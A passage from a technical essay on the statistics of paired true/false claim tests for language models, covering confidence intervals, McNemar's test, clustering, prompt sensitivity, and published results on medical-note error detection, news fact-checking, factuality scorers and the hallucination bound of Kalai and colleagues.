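A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, which here gives 42.3% ± 5.7 points, or about 37% to 48%. The formula fails when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. A model that got none of 20 pairs right would have a standard error of zero, although its true rate could easily be 10%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for such cases, runs from 0 to 16%.

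Youden's J, or D + S − 1, needs a different formula. Give each pair a score of 1 if both verdicts are correct, −1 if both are wrong and 0 if the pair is a tie. The average score is BC − BW, which equals J, and the average squared score is BC + BW. The variance is the second average minus the square of the first, so the standard error is

√([(BC + BW) − (BC − BW)²] / n).

A tester who treated the claims as independent would use √([D(1 − D) + S(1 − S)] / n) instead. For checker B, with D and S both 0.65 and 100 pairs, that gives 6.7 points however the errors fall. The paired formula gives three different answers for the three cases from the previous section:

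| Checker B | BC | BW | J | Paired standard error | 95% interval for J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest BC | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 4.6 points | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| Independent verdicts | 42.25% | 12.25% | 0.30 | 6.7 points | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| Highest BC | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 9.5 points | 0.11 to 0.49 |

The two formulas differ because the paired variance contains an extra term, 2(BC − DS)/n. The term is negative when a model gives both claims the same verdict more often than expected by chance, as nearly all of Cichoń and Dmitruk's models did. For such models, treating the claims as independent overstates the uncertainty in J. The standard error of balanced accuracy is half that of J.

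### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares two yes-or-no results for the same items. It uses only the items on which the results differ and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

One use is to check whether a single model can discriminate at all. A model that can't will have as many both-wrong pairs as both-correct ones, on average. Suppose a model judges 20 pairs and gets 8 both correct, 1 both wrong and 11 tied. If each of the nine untied pairs were a coin toss, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would be

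p = 2 × [C(9, 0) + C(9, 1)] / 2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039.

This is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so the test gives some evidence of discrimination, although the both-correct rate is only 40%.

The other use is to compare two models on the same pairs. Each pair now counts as a success for a model if the model gets both claims right, and the test uses only the pairs on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, gives an invented example with 40 trials that also works for claims. The two systems differ on 10 trials, and their success rates are 15 points apart, so one wins 8 of the 10 and the other wins 2:

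p = 2 × [C(10, 0) + C(10, 1) + C(10, 2)] / 2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 = 0.109.

A gap of 15 points on 40 pairs could therefore easily be due to chance. Islam is mainly concerned with robot simulations in which trials with the same number can start from different conditions. In the invented example, matching trials by number instead of by starting condition changes the result to 16 wins to 0 and the p-value to 0.00003. Testers comparing language models should likewise match results by each pair's identifier, not by its row in a file, because one missing answer can shift every later row.

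When many pairs differ, testers often use an approximation. If one model wins *a* pairs and the other wins *b*, they calculate (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b) and call the difference significant if the result exceeds 3.84. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses the exact calculation for small counts and the approximation for larger ones. The choice matters only in borderline cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054, which is a good reason to choose the version before seeing the results.

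A difference can have a small p-value and still be small. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compared two methods of getting answers from a model, and one did better on 63 of the 92 questions where they differed. The p-value was 0.0005, but the estimated improvement in average accuracy was between 0.14 and 1.15 points.

Response bias affects McNemar's test on both-correct pairs, just as it affects the both-correct rate. To compare two models' discrimination, a tester can subtract one model's score (1, 0 or −1) from the other's on each pair. The standard deviation of these differences divided by √n is the paired standard error, which Miller recommends for any two models that answer the same questions. It is usually smaller than the standard error calculated from two separate intervals, because the same items tend to be hard for both models.

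### How many pairs does a ten-point difference take?

Suppose one model's true both-correct rate is 10 points higher than another's. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with p below 0.05 in a two-sided test. Let δ be the difference and q the share of pairs on which exactly one of the models gets both claims right. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²,

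where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% limit and the 80% chance. With δ at 0.10, this gives:

| Share of pairs on which the models differ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 150 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 40% | 307 |
| 50% | 385 |

The last row applies to models with true rates of 50% and 40% whose successes are unrelated. Comparing models that succeed on many of the same pairs takes fewer pairs. A tester who does not know q can estimate it from a small pilot or plan for about 400 pairs.

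The same formula gives the differences that existing tests can detect. If two models differ on 30% of pairs, a test with 286 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9 points, and a test with 104 pairs has the same chance of detecting a gap of 14.5 points. Small differences take many more pairs to detect, since halving δ roughly quadruples n. Kotawala calculates that 1,028 items are needed to compare two models that are right 65% and 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Three of the five formulas and calculators that Kotawala tried lead to an answer of 515 if the user multiplies the number for two separate groups by one minus the correlation.

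Comparing many models requires even more pairs. Ten models give 45 comparisons, so even if all ten were equally good, two or three comparisons would probably have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, this slightly more than doubles the number of pairs needed. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons among five small models on public tests. By the 80% standard, 11 of the observed gaps were too small for the tests to detect reliably, and the correction raised this to 14. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies a less strict correction, Holm's method, to every comparison rather than only those the user wants to report.

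### Pairs that share a source or a member

The formulas so far assume that the pairs are independent. Zhang and Beheshti's Japanese test set breaks this assumption, because its 190 notes with errors share only 105 clean notes. If a model wrongly flags a clean note that belongs to three pairs, it fails all three.

The remedy is to resample whole clusters, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A cluster is a clean note and all the erroneous notes paired with it. The tester draws 105 clusters at random from the original 105, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the score from all the pairs in the drawn clusters, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval. If several clean notes describe the same patient, the cluster should include all the notes about that patient.

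How much this widens the interval depends on how similar the results within a cluster are. With clusters of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of pairs per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if pairs in the same cluster are no more alike than other pairs and 1 if they always have the same result. The Japanese set has 1.8 pairs per clean note on average. For a both-correct rate of 25%, the standard error would be 3.1 points if the 190 pairs were independent and about 4.2 points if the ICC were 1.

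Larger clusters can increase the standard error much more. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was 1.34 points with clustering taken into account and 0.44 without. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models were 6.6 points apart on a test of 12,032 questions. Detecting that gap would have taken 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with the 14 school subjects treated as clusters, because the lead came mainly from particular subjects. Fourteen clusters are few for such an estimate, and Kotawala found that other ways of grouping the questions gave noticeably different results.

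Testers often create clusters of matched pairs unintentionally. They may write five false versions of one true claim, take ten pairs from the same article, or build the set of four claims about the Sun and Jupiter. Rewordings of one pair also form a cluster, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Instead of resampling, testers can use a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend this approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency.

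### When the prompt matters more than the sample

None of these standard errors include variation caused by changing the prompt. Zhang and Beheshti tested Llama 3.1-70B on 104 pairs of English notes, using two prompts and two decoding methods. The neutral prompt asked for an ordinary medical review, while the conservative one told the model to prefer "no error" if the note was ambiguous. With each prompt, the model either always chose the most probable next word (greedy decoding) or drew words at random according to their probabilities (sampling). Its both-correct rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four combinations. The 95% intervals for these two rates are about ±5.5 and ±9.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 36-point gap.

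The detection and acceptance rates show what changed. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from them with the log-linear correction:

| Setting | Errors detected | Clean notes accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, greedy | 76.0% | 61.5% | 0.99 | −0.20 |
| Conservative, sampling | 84.6% | 48.5% | 0.97 | −0.52 |
| Neutral, sampling | 99.0% | 14.4% | 1.14 | −1.62 |
| Neutral, greedy | 100% | 8.9% | 1.27 | −1.96 |

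With the neutral prompt, the model flagged almost every note. This capped its both-correct rate at about 14%, so the 45.2% must come from the conservative prompt. But d′ was slightly higher with the neutral prompt, though rates this close to 100% make it a rough estimate. The prompt seems to have changed the model's threshold for flagging a note while leaving its ability to recognise errors much the same. A tester who had used only the neutral prompt would have concluded that the model could barely do the task.

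Prompts can also change which model comes out ahead. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 models a multiple-choice science test with 16 combinations of wording and answer order. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt, but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across four tests, 16 of 270 comparisons reversed, and 15 of those involved Llama-3.2-3B. Its drop on the science test was largely due to the format of the examples, since its accuracy recovered from 67% to 89% when the same two examples appeared as earlier turns of a conversation.

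Li and Ni suggest deciding before the analysis which settings to average over. Wording and answer order are incidental, so a tester can average over them. Published results usually specify the number of examples, so each number gets its own result, and a model counts as better only if it scores higher with every number. In tests of claims, prompts with and without an "unsure" option would also need separate results.

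### Fixing the settings in advance

A tester should write down the prompts, decoding settings and scoring rules before running the test, and use the same ones for every model. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt afterwards inflates the score. If four prompts were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the highest of the four scores would on average be about one standard error too high. For a both-correct rate of 27% on 104 pairs, that is more than 4 percentage points.

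The tester should publish the score for each setting, along with the average and the range. To find the standard error of the average, the tester first averages each pair's results over the settings and then calculates the error across pairs, because four runs on 104 pairs do not give 416 independent pairs. Miller gives the same advice for repeated answers to one question, and warns against lowering the temperature to make results look steadier, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the sampling error.

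A tester who uses a threshold to turn doubt scores into verdicts needs to set some pairs aside, find the threshold that works best on them and apply it unchanged to the rest. Each cluster has to go entirely into one set or the other, or the threshold will be tuned partly on claims that reappear in the test. A prompt chosen for its results also has to be tested on data that weren't used to choose it. When Li and Ni checked their conclusions on wordings left out of the analysis, between 1.6% and 5.0% of the clear winners on each test changed. They point out that their confidence intervals cover new questions but not new prompts.

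## What paired tests show about fact-checking

When a patient's medical notes are fact-checked, a missed mistake can lead to the wrong treatment, and doctors learn to ignore warnings if false alarms are frequent. The full results of Zhang and Beheshti's paired tests show how well 15 language models do this job.

### Fifteen models and four sets of medical notes

The two notes in each pair describe the same case and differ in one sentence. In one pair, the cause of an illness is *Haemophilus influenzae* in the clean note and *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in the altered one. Two of the test sets are in English (286 and 104 pairs), one is in Chinese (100), and one is in Japanese (190). The 15 models have 3 to 70 billion parameters, and five had extra medical training. All are open-weight, so a hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient data to another company. Each model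 judged every note separately, without worked examples, using both the neutral and conservative prompts and both decoding methods.

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below the 25% expected from guessing with even odds. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Both correct | Errors detected | Clean notes accepted | Both wrong (approx.) | Right when verdicts differ (approx.) |
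|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 28.0% | 69.4% | 51.4% | 7% | 80% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 25.7% | 47.0% | 73.5% | 5% | 83% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.1% | 61.2% | 56.0% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.0% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 5% | 80% |
| UltraMedical 8B | 20.0% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 12% | 63% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10.2% | 85.2% | 21.0% | 4% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.1% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7% | 49% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.6% | 94.2% | 7.2% | 3% | 59% |

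The last two columns follow from the rule that BC − BW equals the detection rate plus the acceptance rate minus one. They are approximate because the average rates include some altered notes that have no clean partner, and because several Japanese pairs share a clean note.

Zhang and Beheshti's description of the 13 models as falling below the level of random discrimination is too harsh for some of them. Qwen 3-32B judged both notes correctly in 28.0% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But guessing would also get both notes wrong in 25% of pairs, and Qwen 3-32B did so in only about 7%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about 80% of the time. MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1-70B were right about as often in such cases, although each judged both notes correctly in fewer than 25% of pairs. Mistral 7B got both notes wrong as often as it got both right, so its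 verdicts contained almost no information about which note had the error.

Qwen 3-32B is still not a good checker. It gave both notes the same verdict in about 65% of pairs, missed three in ten errors, and wrongly flagged nearly half of the notes that had no errors.

F1 would have been a poor guide to choosing among these models. In 32 of the 60 combinations of model and test set (15 models, four sets), F1 was at least 0.6 while the both-correct rate was below 25%. On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Models that flagged more notes tended to have a higher F1 (correlation 0.85) and a lower both-correct rate (−0.49). Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests on security flaws showed the same pattern.

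Medical training seems to have made models better at telling true claims from false ones, and not only changed how readily they flag claims as false. MedGemma 27B's detection rate was 17 points above its false-alarm rate, compared with 6 points for Gemma 3-27B, the general model of the same size. The medical model did better in four of the five comparisons of this kind, and the exception was a small Phi model. Size helped less consistently. Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters had both-correct rates of 17.0%, 12.1% and 28.0%.

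### A lean that changes with the test set

Many of the models tended to flag notes in one set and pass them in another. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Errors appeared in 50% of the Chinese notes and 64% of the Japanese ones, but that difference would have raised its flag rate by only about one point, because the model was about 6 points more likely to flag an altered note than a clean one.

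Zhang and Beheshti sorted the flag rates into three groups: below 40%, from 40% to 60%, and 60% or more. Eight of the 15 models changed group between test sets. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the bias depends on the language, but flag rates also differed between their two English sets. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 50% of the notes in one and 78% in the other, and UltraMedical 70B flagged 36% and 59%. The test sets come from different sources and contain different types of error, so language is only one possible cause. A hospital can't assume that a threshold chosen on one collection of notes will suit another.

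### Finding the right sentence without judging it

The prompts told the models to quote the exact words they considered wrong, so Zhang and Beheshti could check which sentences the models quoted when they flagged both notes in a pair. On the larger English set, the quotation from the altered note came from the sentence with the error about 70% of the time, compared with 12.6% for sentences picked at random. In 38% of the pairs, the models quoted the altered sentence in one note and the matching, correct sentence in the other, and called both wrong. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can find the relevant sentence but cannot tell whether it is correct.

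A less flattering explanation is that the sentence stands out even without an error, because it often states the diagnosis or the treatment, where anyone would look for a mistake. The published percentages allow a rough check. In 18% of the pairs, the models quoted the relevant sentence in neither note, which leaves at most about 12% in which they quoted it only in the clean note. So they quoted it in about 70% of the altered notes and up to 50% of the clean ones. The error itself seems to have attracted some attention, but comparing this sentence with random ones exaggerates how much. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that prominent terms may account for part of the result.

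These figures are for fairly small models. On the larger English set, the best of them judged both claims in a pair correctly 24.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (August 2025 version). GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy of 0.69 implies that it got both verdicts wrong in only about 4% of pairs, so when its two verdicts differed, they were right roughly nine times in ten. Because GPT-5 mini did this much better despite being a reduced-size model, the results for the other 15 models are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

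### News claims, with and without a search engine

Tests of ordinary claims rarely use matched pairs, but some report verdicts on true and false claims separately. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts with deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories into 697 claims and checked each by hand, finding 165 true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged the claims twice, once from memory and once with the top results of a Google search.

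| | True claims: right | Wrong | No verdict | False claims: right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 87% | 2% | 11% | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| With search results | 68% | 15% | 18% | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models are better at verifying true claims than false ones. From memory, the difference came almost entirely from claims the models didn't judge. GPT-4o seldom called a false claim true, but it gave no verdict on more than half of the false claims. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, by contrast, the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were mostly true. The results probably differ because many true claims in an invented news story are background facts, such as a player's nationality, while the headlines reported single events that the model might never have come across.

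With search, balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, counting missing verdicts as wrong. Overall accuracy rose more, from 50% to 71%, but most of that rise came from the false claims, which made up 76% of the test.

By another measure, GPT-4o did worse with search. Ranking "no verdict" between "true" and "false", like ChatGPT's unsure answers, gives an AUROC of 0.92 from memory and 0.83 with search. GPT-4o ranked the claims well from memory because it confirmed most of the true ones and either rejected the false ones or declined to judge them. With search it gave more verdicts, and more of them were wrong. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 mistakes to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing.

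When a search found nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on about two-thirds of the claims, and most of these verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the lack of results as a sign that the claim was false. Guessing "false" works well in a test where three-quarters of the claims are false, but it would fail on true claims about obscure events. Local news is full of such events, and when GPT-4o answered from memory, it failed to give a correct and properly explained verdict on 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% of those from national ones.

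### What a refusal rate does to a ranking

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on a much larger collection, with 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but returned no verdict on 43% of the claims. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy can only refer to the claims it answered. Multiplying accuracy by the share of claims answered changes the order of the models:

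| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered | Right answers as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | about 63% | about 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

Which column matters depends on what happens to the unanswered claims. If a person checks them, GPT-4o's habit of leaving claims unanswered takes more of their time but causes few mistakes. If nobody checks them, GPT-3.5 gets more claims right.

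Saju and colleagues compare the accuracies with a chance level of 50%, which is too low a baseline if most of the claims are false. About half of their original material came from ClaimReview, a system of tags that fact-checking organisations attach to their articles. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* that fact-checkers rated more than 75% of the claims in their own ClaimReview collection false or misleading. If the same share holds for the claims Saju and colleagues used, a program that always answered "false" would be at least as accurate as all five models.

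The mix of true and false claims could also explain why GPT-4o, surprisingly, was right on 80% of the claims published after its training data ended and only 73% of the earlier ones. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added later data, or that the model relies on how a claim is worded. Recent claims may also be false more often, since Wack and Warren found that the share of "true" verdicts from professional fact-checkers has fallen over the years. A model that tends to answer "false" would then be right more often on newer claims without knowing anything about them. The mix may affect the finding in the title of Saju and colleagues' paper too. GPT-4o was right on 65% of claims stated as facts and 79% of those phrased as opinions, but a fair comparison needs the same share of true claims in both groups.

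### Balanced news claims and newer models

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building a balanced test and planning to renew it every month. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims, and human reviewers checked them. About a third are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous, so a program that always gives the same answer would score about 33%.

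Given evidence published up to three days after each event, Qwen3-235B labeled 82% of the claims correctly, GPT-5.1 81%, GPT-5.2 77% and GPT-4o 74%. The models clearly distinguished true claims from false ones, but they did so using the evidence provided rather than from memory.

Xu and colleagues also tested the models with only evidence from at least three days before the event. In one version of the task, the right answer became "ambiguous" for the 84% of claims that this evidence could not settle. The labels were no longer balanced, and always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, slightly above the best model's 83%. The researchers therefore also report macro F1 over the three labels. Always answering "ambiguous" would score 30% on that measure, while GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 64%.

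### Evidence that seems to support a false claim

Search results and documents do not always settle whether a claim is true, and some false claims cite real studies. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects health claims of this kind. For example, the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 was based on a study that tested a related drug, chloroquine, against an earlier coronavirus in laboratory cells.

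The researchers asked four models, all now old, to judge 84 such claims, first from memory and then with passages from the misused studies. They did the same with 100 true health claims from two other collections, using the evidence that came with those claims.

| Model | False claims called false: memory | With passages | True claims called true: memory | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 62% | 30% | 59% |
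| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 53% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 34% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 78% |

The passages made every model more likely to call a claim true, whether or not it was. GPT-4 gained 5 points on the true claims and lost 34 on the false ones. Llama 2 had detected every false claim from memory, but it had also called 69% of the true claims false, so its perfect score on the false claims largely reflected a tendency to call claims false.

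The drop on false claims may be smaller in practice. Fact-checkers had already published articles on these claims, so the models had probably learned some of the verdicts in training. They would not have that advantage on a new claim, with or without passages. Glockner and colleagues also chose passages only from the study that each claim misuses, whereas a good search would find other research that contradicts the claim.

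Asking a model to look for faulty reasoning does not seem to be a reliable way to tell true claims from false ones. In preliminary experiments, models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims and in 78% to 99% of the true ones. The prompts asked which fallacies were present, not whether there were any, and this wording encourages a model to find one.

### Do warnings improve discernment or only suspicion?

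A prompt can also include a briefing on how misinformation persuades people. Guo and colleagues based one on their analysis of 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, which looked for persuasion strategies such as appeals to fear, borrowed authority and hints of a conspiracy. To test how the briefing affected judgement, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer as 50 simulated American adults and rate 280 claims for believability from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the 240 false claims, and the researchers had compiled the 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. All the claims concerned events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended.

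The main measure was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

| Briefing | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Reminder to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false | 1.00 |
| Persuasion strategies | 1.61 |
| Strategies plus the reminder about persuasive language | 2.06 |

The full briefing lowered the average rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63 and raised that of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69, so it did more than make the simulated readers suspicious. AUROC rose from 0.68 without a briefing to between 0.81 and 0.82 with either of the briefings that explained the strategies. Adding the reminder to the strategies widened the gap between the two average ratings by 0.45 points but barely changed AUROC. The reminder seems to have spread the ratings further apart without making true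 claims more likely to rank above false ones.

With the strategies alone, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it reported no factual knowledge of them. The gap between its belief ratings for true and false claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44, because the ratings for true claims fell while those for false claims did not. A general rise in suspicion would have lowered both. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96. Anyone who adds a warning to a fact-checking prompt should therefore test it on true claims, using the model that will run the prompt.

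These gains are uncertain for two reasons. First, the narrow confidence intervals (2.03 to 2.09 for the full briefing) reflect only variation among the 50 simulated readers. All 50 rated the same 40 true claims, and a different 40 might have moved the result far outside that range. Second, the true and false claims are not matched pairs. They were similar in length, but a language model wrote one group and the other came from news reports and official sources. A briefing about persuasive language might have helped GPT-4o-mini recognise GPT-4o's style. Matched pairs would remove that clue and perhaps much of the benefit.

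The effect on real people was much smaller. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to the same five conditions and had each rate 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80% (p = 0.047, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) but hardly changed on familiar ones.

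The briefing did not make people more cynical about true claims, since average belief in them was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. However, only 85% of the people who had to study the strategies finished the experiment, compared with 92% of the others, so those who finished after studying them may have been more motivated.

Guo and colleagues also ran a one-sided test, in which simulated readers rated 2,000 false claims. Every briefing lowered belief, and the full briefing lowered it most, by 0.60 points. The researchers count this as suppression of belief rather than discernment.

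### Corrupting an answer to test its scorer

Researchers often use another program to score how factual a model's long answers are. FActScore, a widely used method, splits an answer into short claims, checks each against a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports. Comparing an answer's score with that of a corrupted copy shows whether such a scorer detects the corruption.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, VITALERRORS, built from 6,733 queries. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in answer to each query, then made one copy without the most important fact and another with that fact made false. For a query about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original paragraph has Apache, the first copy leaves out that sentence, and the second has Sioux.

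On questions with a single right answer, FActScore averaged 82.6% for the originals, 82.8% for the copies with the fact missing and 76.6% for the copies with the fact falsified. Getting the one fact the reader asked for wrong therefore lowered the score by only 6 points on average. A small drop is almost inevitable because the answers contain about 22 claims each, so one false claim lowers the score by 4 to 5 points if all claims count equally. Leaving out a claim doesn't lower the score, because FActScore checks only the claims an answer contains.

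FActScore may still rank the two versions correctly despite the small drop in average score. If the falsified copy scored even slightly lower every time, within-pair ranking accuracy would be 100%, and the averages don't show how often that happened. But someone who sees a single answer with a score of 77% has no original to compare it with, and many answers with only minor errors will score about the same.

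Wanner and colleagues propose using a language model to pick out the claims that are vital to the question and scoring only those. The average then falls from 72.8% for the originals to 48.7% for the falsified copies. They also tried a simple alarm that goes off if any vital claim lacks support:

| Type of question | Alarm on original answers | Alarm on falsified copies |
|---|---|---|
| Single right answer | 45.0% | 89.5% |
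| Open-ended, such as a request for a biography | 52.7% | 73.8% |

The alarm went off for 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also for 45.0% of the originals. If the originals were all correct, its balanced accuracy would be 72%. The real figure may be higher because GPT-4o probably made some mistakes in the originals. Open-ended questions are harder for the alarm because about 11 claims per answer count as vital, compared with 4, and one unsupported claim is enough to set it off.

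Detecting omissions takes a different check, which starts from a list of facts that a good answer should contain. For questions with a single right answer, this check found at least one vital fact missing from 54.3% of the original answers and 68.1% of the copies with the key fact removed. That 14-point gap is small, given that the change removes the answer to the question. The whole test also relies on GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, corrupted them, labeled the vital claims and checked them. Scorers built on another model might label different claims as vital.

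Testing one corrupted copy of each answer can show only whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested whether the score keeps falling as the answer becomes more false. They took 100 questions with answers from a public collection and had a language model write a correct paraphrase of each answer and four increasingly false versions. They measured how closely the scores followed the level of error using Kendall's tau, which is −1 if every increase in error lowers the score.

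RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer into claims and compares them with a correct reference answer, scored −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Six open-weight models that graded the answers directly scored between −0.70 and −0.86. The method mattered more than model size. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 when it judged answers directly and −0.94 when it only split them into claims and a small, specialised model compared those claims with the reference.

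A judge's marks can track the number of errors in an answer without tracking how much those errors matter. In one example, Gharsallah and colleagues ask from whom the United States won its independence. The first three corrupted answers change dates and other details but still mention the end of British rule, and only the fourth changes "British" to "Spanish". RAGAS should mark each version lower than the one before because each contains more false claims. A judge that gave the first three the same mark would do worse on this test, although all three still answer the question correctly.

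## What discrimination tests show about hallucination

Checking claims and generating them are separate but connected tasks. A model that rarely generates false statements must give them little probability, so its probabilities can help to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this connection in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### From classifying statements to generating them

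The proof starts with a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. They expect real models, which learn from flawed text, to do worse.

They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random, each with the same chance. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. An item counts as "valid" if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. For any model,

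err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the threshold puts in the wrong class.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often the training text is.

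The proof starts with 2 × err_iiv, which equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of valid training text below it, because each class makes up half the items. Every error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the first share cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of those errors. For the second share, the model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there can fall on valid statements, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must fall on errors.

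Birthdays make a convenient example. If the model has to give a day and month, each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". With separate questions, the threshold becomes 1/364 and the ratio 2/364. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model has learned the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000. For the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the right dates for these 200 people end up in the wrong class. That is 20% of the valid items and none of the errors, so err_iiv is 10%. Both the model and the training text are above the threshold 80% of the time, so δ is zero, and

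err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 = 19.5%.

The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many a model will fail to learn. They use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With N training examples, the following holds at least 99% of the time:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

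If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, a well-calibrated model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong when the number of examples, N, is large. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. They point out that their result gives no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or results that follow from rules, such as sums. The earlier bound also relies on assumptions about the facts missing from the training data. According to *Innovation* (2026), without one of these assumptions the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

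### Why a pair score cannot go into the formula

The bound applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't been trained as assistants. If a base model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its imitation, so training tends to push δ toward zero.

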